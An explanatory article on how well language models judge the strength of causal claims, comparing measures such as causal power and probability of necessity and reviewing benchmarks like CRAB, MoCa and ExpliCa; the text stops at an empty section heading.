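# How well language models judge the strength of causal claims, and how to detect hallucinated causal reasoning

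## What does it mean to rate the strength of a causal claim, and to rate it consistently?

A causal claim is a claim that one thing brings about another, or at least makes it more likely. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a causal claim, and so is "last night's frost killed the tomatoes". People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether such links exist and often how strong they are: how much a drug raises the risk of a stroke, or how far a late delivery is to blame for a lost contract. A model will usually answer, with a number if the user wants one. It is hard to judge whether that number is right because statisticians, psychologists and philosophers use the word "strength" for several different quantities, and a rating can be right for one of them and badly wrong for another.

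### Causes, correlations and graphs

*Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (Sprenger, 2017) distinguishes correlation from causation using the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool visits, which tend to rise and fall together. Two things are correlated when knowing about one changes the odds of the other. A full pool is a good sign that ice cream is selling well, but the swimmers need not be the cause, since hot weather increases both. Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder, because people who overlook it can mistake the correlation it produces for a causal link between its two effects.

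Frequencies alone cannot show whether one thing causes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) points out that if A makes B more probable, then B also makes A more probable, whereas causation typically runs only one way. Comparing days of equal heat helps, but only once someone suspects the weather. If the weather explains the whole pattern, a full pool no longer predicts anything about ice cream among equally hot days.

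An intervention is a more direct test. Intervening on something means setting its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. If the town closes the pool for repairs, visits drop to zero whatever the temperature, and the number of visitors no longer carries any information about ice cream sales. Randomised trials work this way, because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment instead of the patient or doctor. A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. If the van sold 300 cones last Saturday, which was hot, how many would it have sold had the day been cool? Nobody can observe a cool version of last Saturday, so the answer has to come from some account of how sales depend on the weather.

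Researchers draw such accounts as causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. Here one arrow runs from hot weather to pool visits and another from hot weather to ice cream sales, with none between visits and sales. An intervention on pool visits removes the arrow leading into them and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. If we add the queue for the changing rooms, with an arrow from pool visits, hot weather causes the queue only indirectly, through the visits. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If we put "people decide to swim" between the weather and the visits, the weather becomes an indirect cause of the visits as well.

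An indirect cause can still be a strong one. Sprenger's account of strength deliberately ignores the number of steps between cause and effect. Sprenger's reason is that a doctor choosing between migraine drugs mainly wants to know how often each one makes the migraine go away, however it works in the body.

### Three things called strength

The doctor's question is about a general tendency, where strength means how much the cause changes the chance of the effect. A coroner or judge asks about a single case, where strength means how much an event contributed to what actually happened. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a single-case claim is "Jill's heavy smoking during the 2000s caused her to develop lung cancer", which is false if Jill never smoked or never developed the disease. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey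 by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), makes the same distinction for language models and lists "causal strength assessment", grading how much one event in a given text contributed to another, as a separate task.

"Strength" can also describe how a causal claim is worded. Health reporters, for example, choose between "is linked to" and "causes". *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) grades such wording on a seven-point scale. The two lowest levels are for texts that say nothing about the relation and texts that deny one. The next levels, in ascending order, are "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", "linked to cancer risk", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases cancer risk". The scale measures how far the writer commits to a causal claim, not the size of the effect,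 so "increases cancer risk" would get the top grade even if wine raised the risk by only a thousandth.

People often read causation into wording that states only an association. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, gave American participants sentences about made-up medical terms, such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben". When participants had to pick a direction, 87% took the sentence to mean that the first term causes the second. Most still chose that reading when a follow-up study let them answer that a third factor caused both. When the wording was only "is associated with", most chose the third factor, but 47% still chose a cause in one direction or the other. Specialists also read causation into such wording. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022), over half of the reviewers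 who rated the word "association" found at least some causal implication in it. Ordinary readers also seem to distinguish fewer levels of strength than Sumner's seven. A replication of that work, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, cites a finding by Adams and colleagues that readers do not consistently tell "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with" apart.

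Writers also state causal claims more strongly than their sources do. Sumner and colleagues examined 182 press releases from leading British universities about correlational research, and a third made a stronger causal claim than the journal article did. When the press release overstated the claim, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* found the same problem in 27% of the statements it checked in diabetes guidelines. Language models learn from text like this, so firm wording in a model's answer is weak evidence that an effect is large, and not much better evidence that it is well supported.

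### One set of frequencies, several strengths

A gardener tosses a coin for each of 200 plants to decide which get a new plant food. Of the 100 fed plants, 82 flower, and of the 100 unfed plants, 10 do. How strong a cause of flowering is the food?

The obvious measure is the difference between the two chances, 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72. Psychologists long used this quantity to model how people learn about causes. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, argued that it understates what a cause can do whenever the effect sometimes happens anyway. Some of the fed plants would have flowered unaided, and on those the food had no chance to show its effect. Cheng's alternative, causal power, is the chance that the cause produces the effect in a case where nothing else would have. The derivation assumes that the cause and everything else in the background work independently of each other. Write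 *p* for the power of the food and *b* for the chance of flowering without it. A fed plant flowers if the food makes it flower, or the background does, or both, so

P(flower | fed) = *p* + *b* − *pb*.

Rearranging gives

*p* = (P(flower | fed) − *b*) / (1 − *b*) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

We can do the same calculation by counting plants. About 10 of the 100 fed plants would have flowered without the food. The food could make a difference only to the other 90, and it did for 72 of them.

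The probability of necessity suits questions about a particular event, such as whether the food was responsible for one fed plant's flowering. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the chance that the effect would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred. Of the 82 fed plants that flowered, 10 would have flowered anyway, so the probability of necessity is 72/82, or about 0.88. Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which describes what a kind of cause tends to do. It is the chance that the cause would bring about the effect in a case that had neither, and they show that under the same assumptions it equals Cheng's causal power.

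Sprenger lists seven measures of strength from the literature. The values below compare a few of them with the probability of necessity for the gardener's plants.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.82 − 0.10 | 0.72 | Extra share of plants that flower when fed |
| Causal power, or probability of sufficiency | 0.72 / 0.90 | 0.80 | Chance that the food works on a plant that would otherwise not flower |
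| Probability of necessity | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.88 | Chance that a fed plant in flower needed the food |
| Rise above the overall rate | 0.82 − 0.46 | 0.36 | Gain over the average plant, when half are fed |
| Ratio | 0.82 / 0.10 | 8.2 | How many times likelier flowering becomes |

So a model told to "rate this from 0 to 100" could correctly reply 36, 72, 80 or 88. Rankings have the same problem. Suppose one plant food raises flowering from 0% to 50%, and another raises it from 80% to 100%. The second is stronger by causal power (1.0 against 0.5) but much weaker by probability of necessity (0.2 against 1.0). A user may also read the scale as confidence that any link exists, which differs from strength because a big enough trial can leave no doubt about a tiny effect.

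Philosophers and psychologists have argued over which measure should count as causal strength. Sprenger defends the plain difference, partly because it is additive. If extra homework raises the chance of passing an exam with honours and also the chance of an ordinary pass, its strength as a cause of passing at all should be the sum of the two. Among measures that compare the chance of the effect with and without the cause, only differences have this property. Causal power lacks it because widening the effect to include an outcome that the cause doesn't influence shrinks the denominator and raises the score. Cheng's case rests on how people judge causes. For the same difference in probability, the theory predicts higher ratings when the effect is already common without the cause, and Cheng interprets the experiments as supporting this. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, since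 Sprenger wants a measure that predicts the results of interventions and sets aside responsibility in single cases. A question that asks a language model to rate causal strength therefore has to specify which quantity to rate.

Every figure in the table except the raw arithmetic depends on assumptions. The coin toss rules out confounding. If the gardener had fed the plants that already looked healthiest, the difference of 0.72 would partly measure health. The figures for power and necessity also assume that the food never stops a plant from flowering. Without that assumption, Tian and Pearl's formulas give only ranges, from 0.88 to 1 for the probability of necessity and from 0.80 to 0.91 for the probability of sufficiency. Both probabilities reach their upper limits if the food prevents flowering in all 10 plants that would have flowered without it and causes flowering in 82 of the other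 90.

Sometimes the data are not enough to rate a cause's strength. Cheng describes an allergy test in which a doctor scratched a patient's back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives appeared at every spot because the patient was allergic to being scratched. The foods made no difference to the hives, but nobody could conclude that they were harmless. In the formula for causal power, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the strength is undefined. A model that rates such a cause at 0 is wrong, and should instead answer that the data cannot determine its strength.

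A causal effect can be weak as a general tendency but decisive in a single case, as a lawsuit invented by Tian and Pearl shows. In a randomised trial of a drug, 16 of 1,000 people who take it die, against 14 of 1,000 who do not. The manufacturer calls the effect minor, and as a general tendency it is, with a difference of only 0.002. Among people who choose for themselves, however, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. At the trial's death rate for people not given the drug, 28 of those 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The non-users already account for 28 deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. The probability of necessity, which is the probability that a user who died would otherwise have lived, is therefore 1, sampling error aside. The trial alone would have suggested 0.125. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers, but the logic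 holds, and a model that answered "very weak" to the general question and "almost certainly" to the question about the dead user would be right both times.

### Accuracy, stability, coherence and calibration

Once the question is fixed, answers can still fail in accuracy, stability or coherence. An answer is accurate if it is close to a reference, which may be a calculation, a known fact or the average rating of a group of people. It is stable if it stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded. Answers to different questions are coherent if they can all be true together. Suppose a researcher asks three imaginary models what percentage of the gardener's plants flower with the food, what percentage flower without it, and what the difference is in percentage points, then asks for the difference again in new words.

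| | With food | Without food | Difference | Difference, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 82 | 10 | 72 | 72 |
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Model B | 80 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| Model C | 82 | 10 | 72 | 50 |

Model A's answers are stable, and they are coherent because 60 − 30 is 30, but they are all wrong. Model B's answers are all within two points of the truth, but 80, 12 and 72 cannot all be true, because 80 − 12 is 68. Model C would get a perfect score on any test that asked each question once, and its instability shows only when the questions are reworded. Perfect accuracy would guarantee stability and coherence, since true answers never contradict one another. Anything less guarantees neither, so researchers have to test for them separately. They can do so without knowing the right answers.

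Coherence takes different forms depending on how the questions are related. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (Cui, Milikic et al., 2024) requires a causal strength score to rise when a supporter, a fact that strengthens the claim, is added to the cause, and to fall when a defeater, a fact that weakens it, is added. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) tests whether a model's answers to plain and counterfactual questions agree, using arithmetic problems with known answers. González and Nori asked OpenAI models ten times whether each number from 1 to 50 is divisible by 6, then put the problem in counterfactual form. GPT-3.5-turbo was almost flawless on the plain questions but wrong on more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones. GPT-4 made few errors on both.

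They also computed the probabilities of causation using the models' answers as data. Over the numbers 1 to 400, divisibility by 3 has a probability of necessity of 1 for divisibility by 6. Its probability of sufficiency is one half, because half the numbers not divisible by 3 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3. GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 and 0.505. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo both date from 2023 and are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers still clearly shows that a real model can be accurate without being coherent.

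Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and it can only be measured over many answers. A model that gives 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right is well calibrated, but not very useful. A model that gives the same confidence and gets 90 right is more accurate about causes but less well calibrated. A model that gives 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time is dangerous, particularly if its answers are also stable, because people tend to assume that a stable answer is sound.

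### Two faults that share the name hallucination

In writing about language models, "hallucination" usually covers any false or nonsensical output. Researchers use "causal hallucination" more narrowly, for a causal link that a model asserts without support from the text or data the user supplied, even if the link holds in the world. For example, a model might read "The pool was packed on Saturday. The ice cream van had sold out by three" and report that the crowd at the pool made the van sell out. Zhao and colleagues describe a less familiar, opposite fault, causal neglect, in models of the Chinese Qwen family, which often declined to infer a cause for lack of information when the passage contained enough. A model could avoid causal hallucination by always answering "no cause", so a low rate of false links is hard to interpret without a count of the real links missed.

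A faulty argument is harder to spot, because the conclusion may be true. In "Hot weather raises ice cream sales, since the van sells most when the pool is full", the conclusion is true but the reason given does not establish it. An argument may also be sound but have played no part in producing the answer. Suppose a user mentions in passing that the boss attributes the higher sales to the heat, and the model agrees, with an argument about temperature and thirst, but would have agreed just as readily if the boss had credited the school holidays. Reading the argument closely would not reveal this. An evaluator would have to change the remark about the boss and see whether the verdict changed too. Most evaluations neither examine the argument nor run this kind of test. Zhao and colleagues note that evaluations often rely on the accuracy of the final answer, partly because grading the steps in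 between is difficult to automate.

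## How closely do models' strength ratings match people's?

We can calculate how strongly the gardener's plant food causes flowering, but not how strongly Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter drove users away, because the purchase happened once and nobody knows how many people would have left anyway. To test models on events like this, researchers collect ratings of causal strength from people and measure how close the models' ratings come.

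### News events rated from 0 to 100

Romanou, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *CRAB*, built such a test from 173 articles on 20 news stories, including the Twitter purchase, the Notre-Dame fire and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They used GPT-3, a 2022 OpenAI model, to pick out the main events, and two experts removed the faulty ones, leaving 384. They then paired events within each story, which gave 2,730 pairs. The two events came from the same article in 360 pairs and from different articles in the rest.

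At least seven workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read the articles and rated each pair from 0 (no causal relationship) to 100 (a strong one). Romanou and colleagues averaged the ratings and sorted the averages into four classes: no causality (below 20), low (20 to 50), medium (50 to 80) and high (above 80). About a quarter of the pairs had an average near a boundary and widely scattered ratings, so three experts chose between the neighbouring classes for those pairs.

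The researchers then tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and a small open model called Flan-Alpaca. They first asked for a score between 0 and 100, and none of the models produced a usable number. The scores became usable once the prompt described the ranges, for example that a score above 80 meant the first event was definitely responsible for the second. The paper does not explain the failure, but one likely reason is that the first prompt didn't define what the number should measure. The workers had descriptions of the ranges from the start.

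Romanou and colleagues scored the models by macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the pairs in that class that the model found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. A model that rated every pair "low" would be right about 36% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 13 out of 100.

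| Task | Flan-Alpaca | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score from 0 to 100 (four classes) | 21.6 | 25.8 | 54.7 | about 24 |
| Choose one of the four classes | 11.0 | 35.0 | 45.6 | about 24 |
| Say yes or no | 60.1 | 57.2 | 73.9 | about 50 |
| Pick the main cause out of four events | 39.9 | 59.7 | 53.8 | about 25 |

When the models had to give a number, only GPT-4 did clearly better than guessing. It did nine points better with numbers than with the named classes, while GPT-3 did nine points worse. The format may not fully explain these differences, since the two prompts also described the classes in different words.

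GPT-4's number scores were better for pairs from the same article (59.0) than for pairs from different ones (53.7), probably because reporters often state the link outright when they mention two events together. When it had to pick the main cause of an event, GPT-4 wrongly chose one from the same article a third of the time. It also did much better on this task for events before January 2022 (63.3), the training data cut-off given in the paper, than for later ones (44.5), so some of its success may have come from memorized news coverage. Similarly, a model that Romanou and colleagues trained on part of CRAB scored 60.8 on the four classes when the test pairs came from the same stories as the training pairs, but 29.4 when they came from newer stories.

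Judging a single pair is easier than judging every candidate cause of an event. Most events in CRAB have several candidate causes, and GPT-4 classified all of an event's candidates correctly only 6.1% of the time.

### Did the models see stronger causes than people did?

Romanou and colleagues report that the models' mistakes tended to overstate causal strength. The models often rated medium pairs as high and pairs with no causal link as medium. The paper concludes that models "hallucinate stronger causal relationships than humans perceive". To check how general this pattern was, we can use GPT-4's precision and recall on the four named classes to work out approximately how many times it used each class.

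| Class | Pairs in the reference | GPT-4's use of the class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 722 | about 770 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Medium | 685 | about 740 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Low | 968 | about 790 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| None | 324 | about 410 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

GPT-4 used "high" and "medium" somewhat too often, as the paper's conclusion would suggest, but it also used "none" too often. It used "low", the most common class in the reference, too rarely. If we number the classes from 1 for "none" to 4 for "high", the average is 2.67 for the reference and about 2.69 for GPT-4, which is barely higher. Part of the reported pattern was also unavoidable, since a pair in the bottom class can only be misrated upwards.

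The yes-or-no results can also be read less harshly. GPT-3 and GPT-4 tended to answer "yes" when the human score was above 50, and they matched people less well when the researchers counted only the strongest links as causes. Romanou and colleagues would prefer a model to say yes only to the main causes. But the question was only whether one event caused the other, and "yes" is a reasonable answer for an event that people rated at 60.

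*CLEAR-3K* (2026) provides more recent evidence that bigger models do lean towards "yes". It tested 21 models on whether one statement causally explains another. The smaller models rejected too many explanations, while the larger ones accepted too many, often because the two statements were about similar things. The largest model had 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and even the best model's answers had a correlation of only 0.55 with the right ones. However, the test measured only whether models accept or reject a link, and a model that accepts too many links doesn't necessarily exaggerate the strength of the real ones.

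### What accuracy means when people disagree

The CRAB workers did not agree much with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, was 0.28, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. It rose to 0.38 when only pairs from the top and bottom classes were counted, and fell to between 0.04 and 0.12 when only pairs from two neighbouring classes were counted. So the workers could tell a strong cause from no cause some of the time, but hardly agreed on whether a cause was medium or high.

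The experts reached 0.70, which is much higher but not directly comparable, because they judged only the doubtful pairs, could see the crowd's average, and chose only between neighbouring classes. Three experts who start from the same number and can move it only one step will tend to give similar ratings.

Averaging makes the reference steadier than any one worker. If the disagreements are random noise, and if we treat alpha as a rough correlation *r* between single raters, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the correlation between the averages of two separate panels of *k* raters:

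*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = (7 × 0.28) / (1 + 6 × 0.28) ≈ 0.73.

A second panel of seven workers would therefore have put many pairs in different classes, so GPT-4 could be marked wrong on those pairs for a reasonable answer. A human baseline would be the macro-F1 of a single worker measured against the average of the others. Romanou and colleagues do not report one, so we can't tell whether GPT-4's 54.7 was below an ordinary reader's score.

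Some of the disagreement probably came from the instructions. The workers' instructions described the top range as "definitely responsible", the next as responsible through intermediate events, and the one below that as cases where the article gives no clue to a connection. This scale mixes certainty, directness and lack of evidence. A worker who thought the Twitter purchase had been decisive for something several steps later had to choose between giving it a top rating and following the instructions, which put it in the second range. The models' prompt described the range from 50 to 80 differently, as cases where the first event "might have been responsible", so a model could follow its instructions perfectly and still choose a different class from the workers.

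Another way to handle disagreement among people is to count it as one of the correct answers. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 144 short stories from psychology papers and asked 25 people per story whether someone or something had caused the outcome. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs up too, although he is not allowed to, and the horse breaks. People usually pick the person who broke a rule, so they tend to say that Billy caused it, even though the horse would not have broken if either child had stayed off.

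Most people said yes on 48 stories and no on 50. On the other 46, people were split, with between 40% and 60% saying yes, and a model matched them only if it was split too. GPT-4 matched people on 43.1% of the stories, the best result of any model in the study. That is a poor score, since answering "no" every time would have matched on 35%. But a model that always gave a clear yes or no could have matched on at most 68%, however well it understood the stories.

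Nie and colleagues call their measure "agreement" instead of "accuracy" to avoid implying that a higher score is always better. The same caution seems right for CRAB. A high score on either test would mean that a model judges events much as people do, including how readily it blames rule-breakers. Such a model would be useful for predicting how a jury or a newspaper's readers will see a case. But the average human rating is only indirect evidence for an insurer who wants to know whether the horse would have broken without Billy.

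### Problems with a right answer

Psychologists can avoid this difficulty by inventing a case and supplying the frequencies. In *Causal Inference and Large Language Models from the Causal Invariance Framework*, Wong (2023) gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT-4 ten problems that Buehner, Cheng and Clifford had used with people in 2003. Each described a randomised trial of an allergy medicine that might cause or prevent headaches as a side effect. In one, 50% of the placebo group and 100% of the treated group had headaches.

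The model first had to answer whether the medicine caused headaches, prevented them or had no effect. If it answered "caused", it then had to estimate how many of 100 people without a headache would have one after taking the medicine. If it answered "prevented", it had to estimate how many of 100 people with a headache the medicine would cure. Unlike "rate this from 0 to 100", these questions specify which measure of strength to report, Cheng's causal power. In the example the answer is 100, because everyone who would otherwise have had no headache got one.

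People did this very well. Their average answers to the ten problems correlated at 0.992 with causal power, and at 0.852 with the plain difference between the two rates. GPT-3 got the direction right on only five or six of the ten problems. It concluded that the medicine in the example prevented headaches, and Wong suspects this was because it associated medicine with prevention. Its estimates of strength correlated with people's average answers at between 0.11 and 0.41, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. ChatGPT-4 got all ten directions right, but its estimates correlated at only 0.185 with people's.

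Both models tended to give the headache rate in the treated group as their rating and ignore the placebo group. This shortcut is easy to miss because it sometimes gives nearly the right answer. For the gardener's plants, it would give 82, two points from the causal power of 80. But if 80% of the placebo group and 90% of the treated group had headaches, it would give 90, while the causal power would be 0.10 / 0.20, or 50 in 100.

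Ten problems are too few to rank the two models. A correlation across ten problems has to exceed about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of these is close to that. The study does show that ChatGPT-4 could identify the direction of a medicine's effect without being able to judge its strength. The problems need only one subtraction and one division, so it would be surprising if a leading model of 2026 still failed them.

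### What GPT-4 expected before it saw any data

A rating of strength depends partly on the rater's prior, which is what they expected before seeing the evidence. Someone who expects most causes to work either almost always or almost never will judge a small, ambiguous trial differently from someone without that expectation. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) measured GPT-4's prior for causal strength with iterated learning, a technique psychologists had already used on people.

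The prompt described an experiment on whether a protein affects a gene. Sixteen DNA fragments had contact with the protein and sixteen did not, and the prompt stated how often the gene was active in each group. GPT-4 then estimated how strongly the background causes and the protein each affected the gene. A program used those estimates to randomly generate new results, which it gave to GPT-4 in the next prompt.

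Suppose GPT-4 estimated a strength of 0.3 for the background and 0.7 for the protein. The gene would then be active in 0.3 + 0.7 − (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.79 of the exposed fragments, by the same formula used for the fed plants, and in 0.30 of the others. The next prompt might show the gene active in 13 of 16 exposed fragments and 5 of 16 others. For proteins that suppress the gene, the program instead multiplied the background strength by one minus the protein's strength.

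Each new estimate combines the latest data with GPT-4's expectations. The random draws gradually erase the influence of the starting values, while the expectations push the estimates in the same direction at every step. After enough steps, the distribution of the estimates should match the prior. The proof assumes a learner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses each answer with a probability equal to its belief in that answer, and GPT-4 may only roughly fit that description. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps from four starting points. The estimates stabilized after seven steps for proteins that activate the gene and eight for those that suppress it.

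The resulting priors looked much like those from the earlier experiments with people, for the protein story and for four other stories about causes that produce an effect. Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye because the human results were available only as plots.

They also checked whether the prior explained GPT-4's behaviour by asking GPT-4 to judge new sets of data and trying to predict its answers with three priors. The first was the prior from the chains, and the second treated all strengths as equally likely. The third, which other researchers had proposed for people, favoured cases where one cause produces almost all of the effect.

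| Prior | Correlation, activating | Typical error, activating | Correlation, suppressing | Typical error, suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the chains | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| All strengths equally likely | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| One cause does almost all the work | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The prior from the chains did best on three of the four measures, but it was barely better than assuming that GPT-4 had no expectations. The errors are also large for quantities that run from 0 to 1. So even if GPT-4 and people start with similar expectations, that is a weak reason to trust GPT-4's estimate in a particular case.

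These correlations are much higher than those in Wong's study, but the two studies of causal power measured different things. Wong compared ChatGPT-4 with people, whereas Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4 with a mathematical model that used GPT-4's own prior. Zhu and Griffiths' data also covered a wide range of frequencies, so even a model that only repeated the treated group's rate would get a fairly high correlation for causes that produce an effect.

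### A bias that models only partly share

In *Chain Versus Common Cause* (2024), Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues compared how 323 people and three models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous) rated the same causal link. In one scenario, some participants read only that loan defaults lead to inflation. A second group also read that high interest rates lead to the defaults, forming a chain, and a third group also read that the defaults have a second effect. Everyone rated how likely it was that defaults lead to inflation. The extra event makes no difference to that link, so the ratings should have been the same.

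People rated the link about 7.5 points higher in the chain than on its own, and 8.7 points higher than when the defaults had two effects. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that a cause in the middle of a chain looks like part of a mechanism and therefore seems more reliable. The evidence for the human bias is not strong, though, because a second analysis found the same data slightly more likely if there was no difference.

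The models' average rating of the link was 67.6 in a chain, 64.9 when the cause had a second effect and 55.1 on its own. Keshmirian and colleagues emphasise that models and people both rated the link highest in the chain. But the models also rated it almost ten points higher with a second effect than on its own, while people's ratings did not reliably differ between those two cases. A simpler explanation is that the models gave higher ratings whenever the scenario mentioned a third event.

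The resemblance also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The models' ratings were closest to people's at high temperatures, above 1. At zero, GPT-4 rated the link the same whether it was part of a chain or its cause also had a second effect. It is hard to say that GPT-4 shares a human bias if the bias appears only when its answers are made more random.

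### Grading the wording of scientific claims

Grading how firmly a sentence asserts a cause should be easier, since all the evidence is in the sentence. In *Can ChatGPT Understand Causal Language in Science Claims?*, Kim, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested how well ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5-Turbo, could do this. They used four grades, which earlier studies had condensed from Sumner and colleagues' seven: directly causal, conditionally causal, correlational and no relationship. A conditionally causal claim is hedged with a word such as "may", "could" or "appears". Human annotators had already graded the sentences, which came from press releases and the conclusions of medical papers.

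On 200 sentences, 50 of each kind, ChatGPT had a macro-F1 of 48.6. BioBERT, a much smaller model trained on thousands of graded sentences in 2019, had reached 88.1 on the same task. ChatGPT had the most trouble with conditional claims, where its F1 was 16.4. It labelled about three quarters of them correlational, along with more than half of the directly causal claims. It therefore tended to underrate causal strength, the opposite of what Romanou and colleagues reported for news events.

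Kim and colleagues then asked ChatGPT what a conditional causal relationship was. Its output described one thing causing another under certain conditions, as when a drug works only in older patients. That is an ordinary meaning of the phrase, but not the one the researchers intended. When they replaced "conditional causal" with "possible direct causal", the F1 for these claims rose to 57.8 and the macro-F1 to 63.1. The human annotators didn't have this problem because they worked from a written definition.

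With the better wording, ChatGPT recognised 37 of the 50 hedged claims, but it also put 19 of the 50 directly causal claims and 14 of the 50 correlational ones into the "possible" class. Adams and colleagues' work on headlines showed that human readers have trouble with the same boundary. Some researchers avoid drawing it. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), which used a BioBERT classifier for the grading, merged conditional claims with correlational ones before counting causal claims in 81,132 abstracts.

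Kim and colleagues dropped the conditional claims for their remaining tests and tried five prompts that asked for the same three labels in different ways. Agreement between pairs of prompts, measured with Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.199 to 0.656. Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. At the lower end, two people who worded the same question differently could get answers from the same model that agree only a little more than chance.

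Repeating one prompt on three successive days gave an average kappa between runs of 0.813 for the medical papers and 0.701 for the press releases. Many individual press release labels changed between runs, but the macro-F1 stayed between 62.8 and 63.8 and so did not reflect the changes. Those changes matter to anyone using a model to grade a particular press release.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

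All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, most from 2022 or 2023. No one seems to have published a rerun of CRAB, Wong's headache problems, Zhu and Griffiths's chains or Kim and colleagues' grading task on a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies address related questions, but few have people and models rate strength on the same scale.

*ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to testing this. The researchers joined 600 pairs of sentences with "so", "because", "then" or "after", in both orders, and had 15 English speakers rate from 1 to 10 how well the connecting word fitted. For example, "so" fits well between a sentence about walking in the rain for an hour and one about getting sick. Seven models rated the same 4,800 combinations between November 2024 and January 2025. The ratings measure whether a causal word is acceptable, which is not quite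 the same as how strong the cause is.

GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with people's when software forced it to reply with a valid rating, but only 0.46 when it could reply freely. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was higher when it replied freely (0.66) than when it was forced to give a valid rating (0.38). Miliani and colleagues scored a missing rating as −1, which may explain part of GPT-4o's drop. Correlation doesn't measure whether ratings are too high or too low overall. GPT-4o tended to rate lower than people did, and Google's small Gemma 2 model tended to rate higher. The models also often treated events that merely followed one another as cause and effect.

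Larger models agreed with people much more often. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model's ratings favored the same connecting word as people's ratings on 27% of items, compared with 68% for a model 64 times larger. Today's leading models would probably do better still, particularly since *ExpliCa* left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Other recent work collects numerical judgments from newer models but doesn't compare their ratings of causal strength with people's. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) asked models for ratings from 0 to 100 in cases where the supposed cause had no effect, but included no human comparison. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people, but on the probability of events with two possible causes. *Causal Strengths and Leaky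 Beliefs* (2025) infers the causal strengths that would best explain judgments of that kind, so the models never rate strength directly.

Researchers also still give models scales that are easy to mistake for measures of strength. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) has models rate pairs of variables from −10 to 10. Its prompt describes only five points on the scale (−10, −5, 0, +5 and +10). It describes +10 as "strong evidence" that the first variable influences the second, directly or indirectly, so a high rating indicates confidence that a link exists, not the size of the effect.

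## Does the answer change when the question is reworded?

"Did the late delivery cause the loss of the contract?" and "Was the loss of the contract caused by the late delivery?" are the same question, so a model that answers yes to one and no to the other must be wrong on one of them. Testing for this inconsistency requires rewordings that keep the meaning, which are harder to write than they look.

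"Was the late delivery linked to the loss?" is a weaker question than the original, since a link need not be causal. Other rewordings turn a question about the world into a question about a text. In *Causally fooled in the name of being honest?*, García Corral, Béchara and colleagues (2025) asked Google's small Gemma 7B model whether the sentence "I couldn't land in Tokyo because Godzilla took over the runway" was causal. The model answered no because Godzilla does not exist, but the sentence still states a cause. A good model should answer yes to "Does this sentence state a cause?" and no to "Did Godzilla cause this?", and the difference should not count as instability.

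### Active and passive voice

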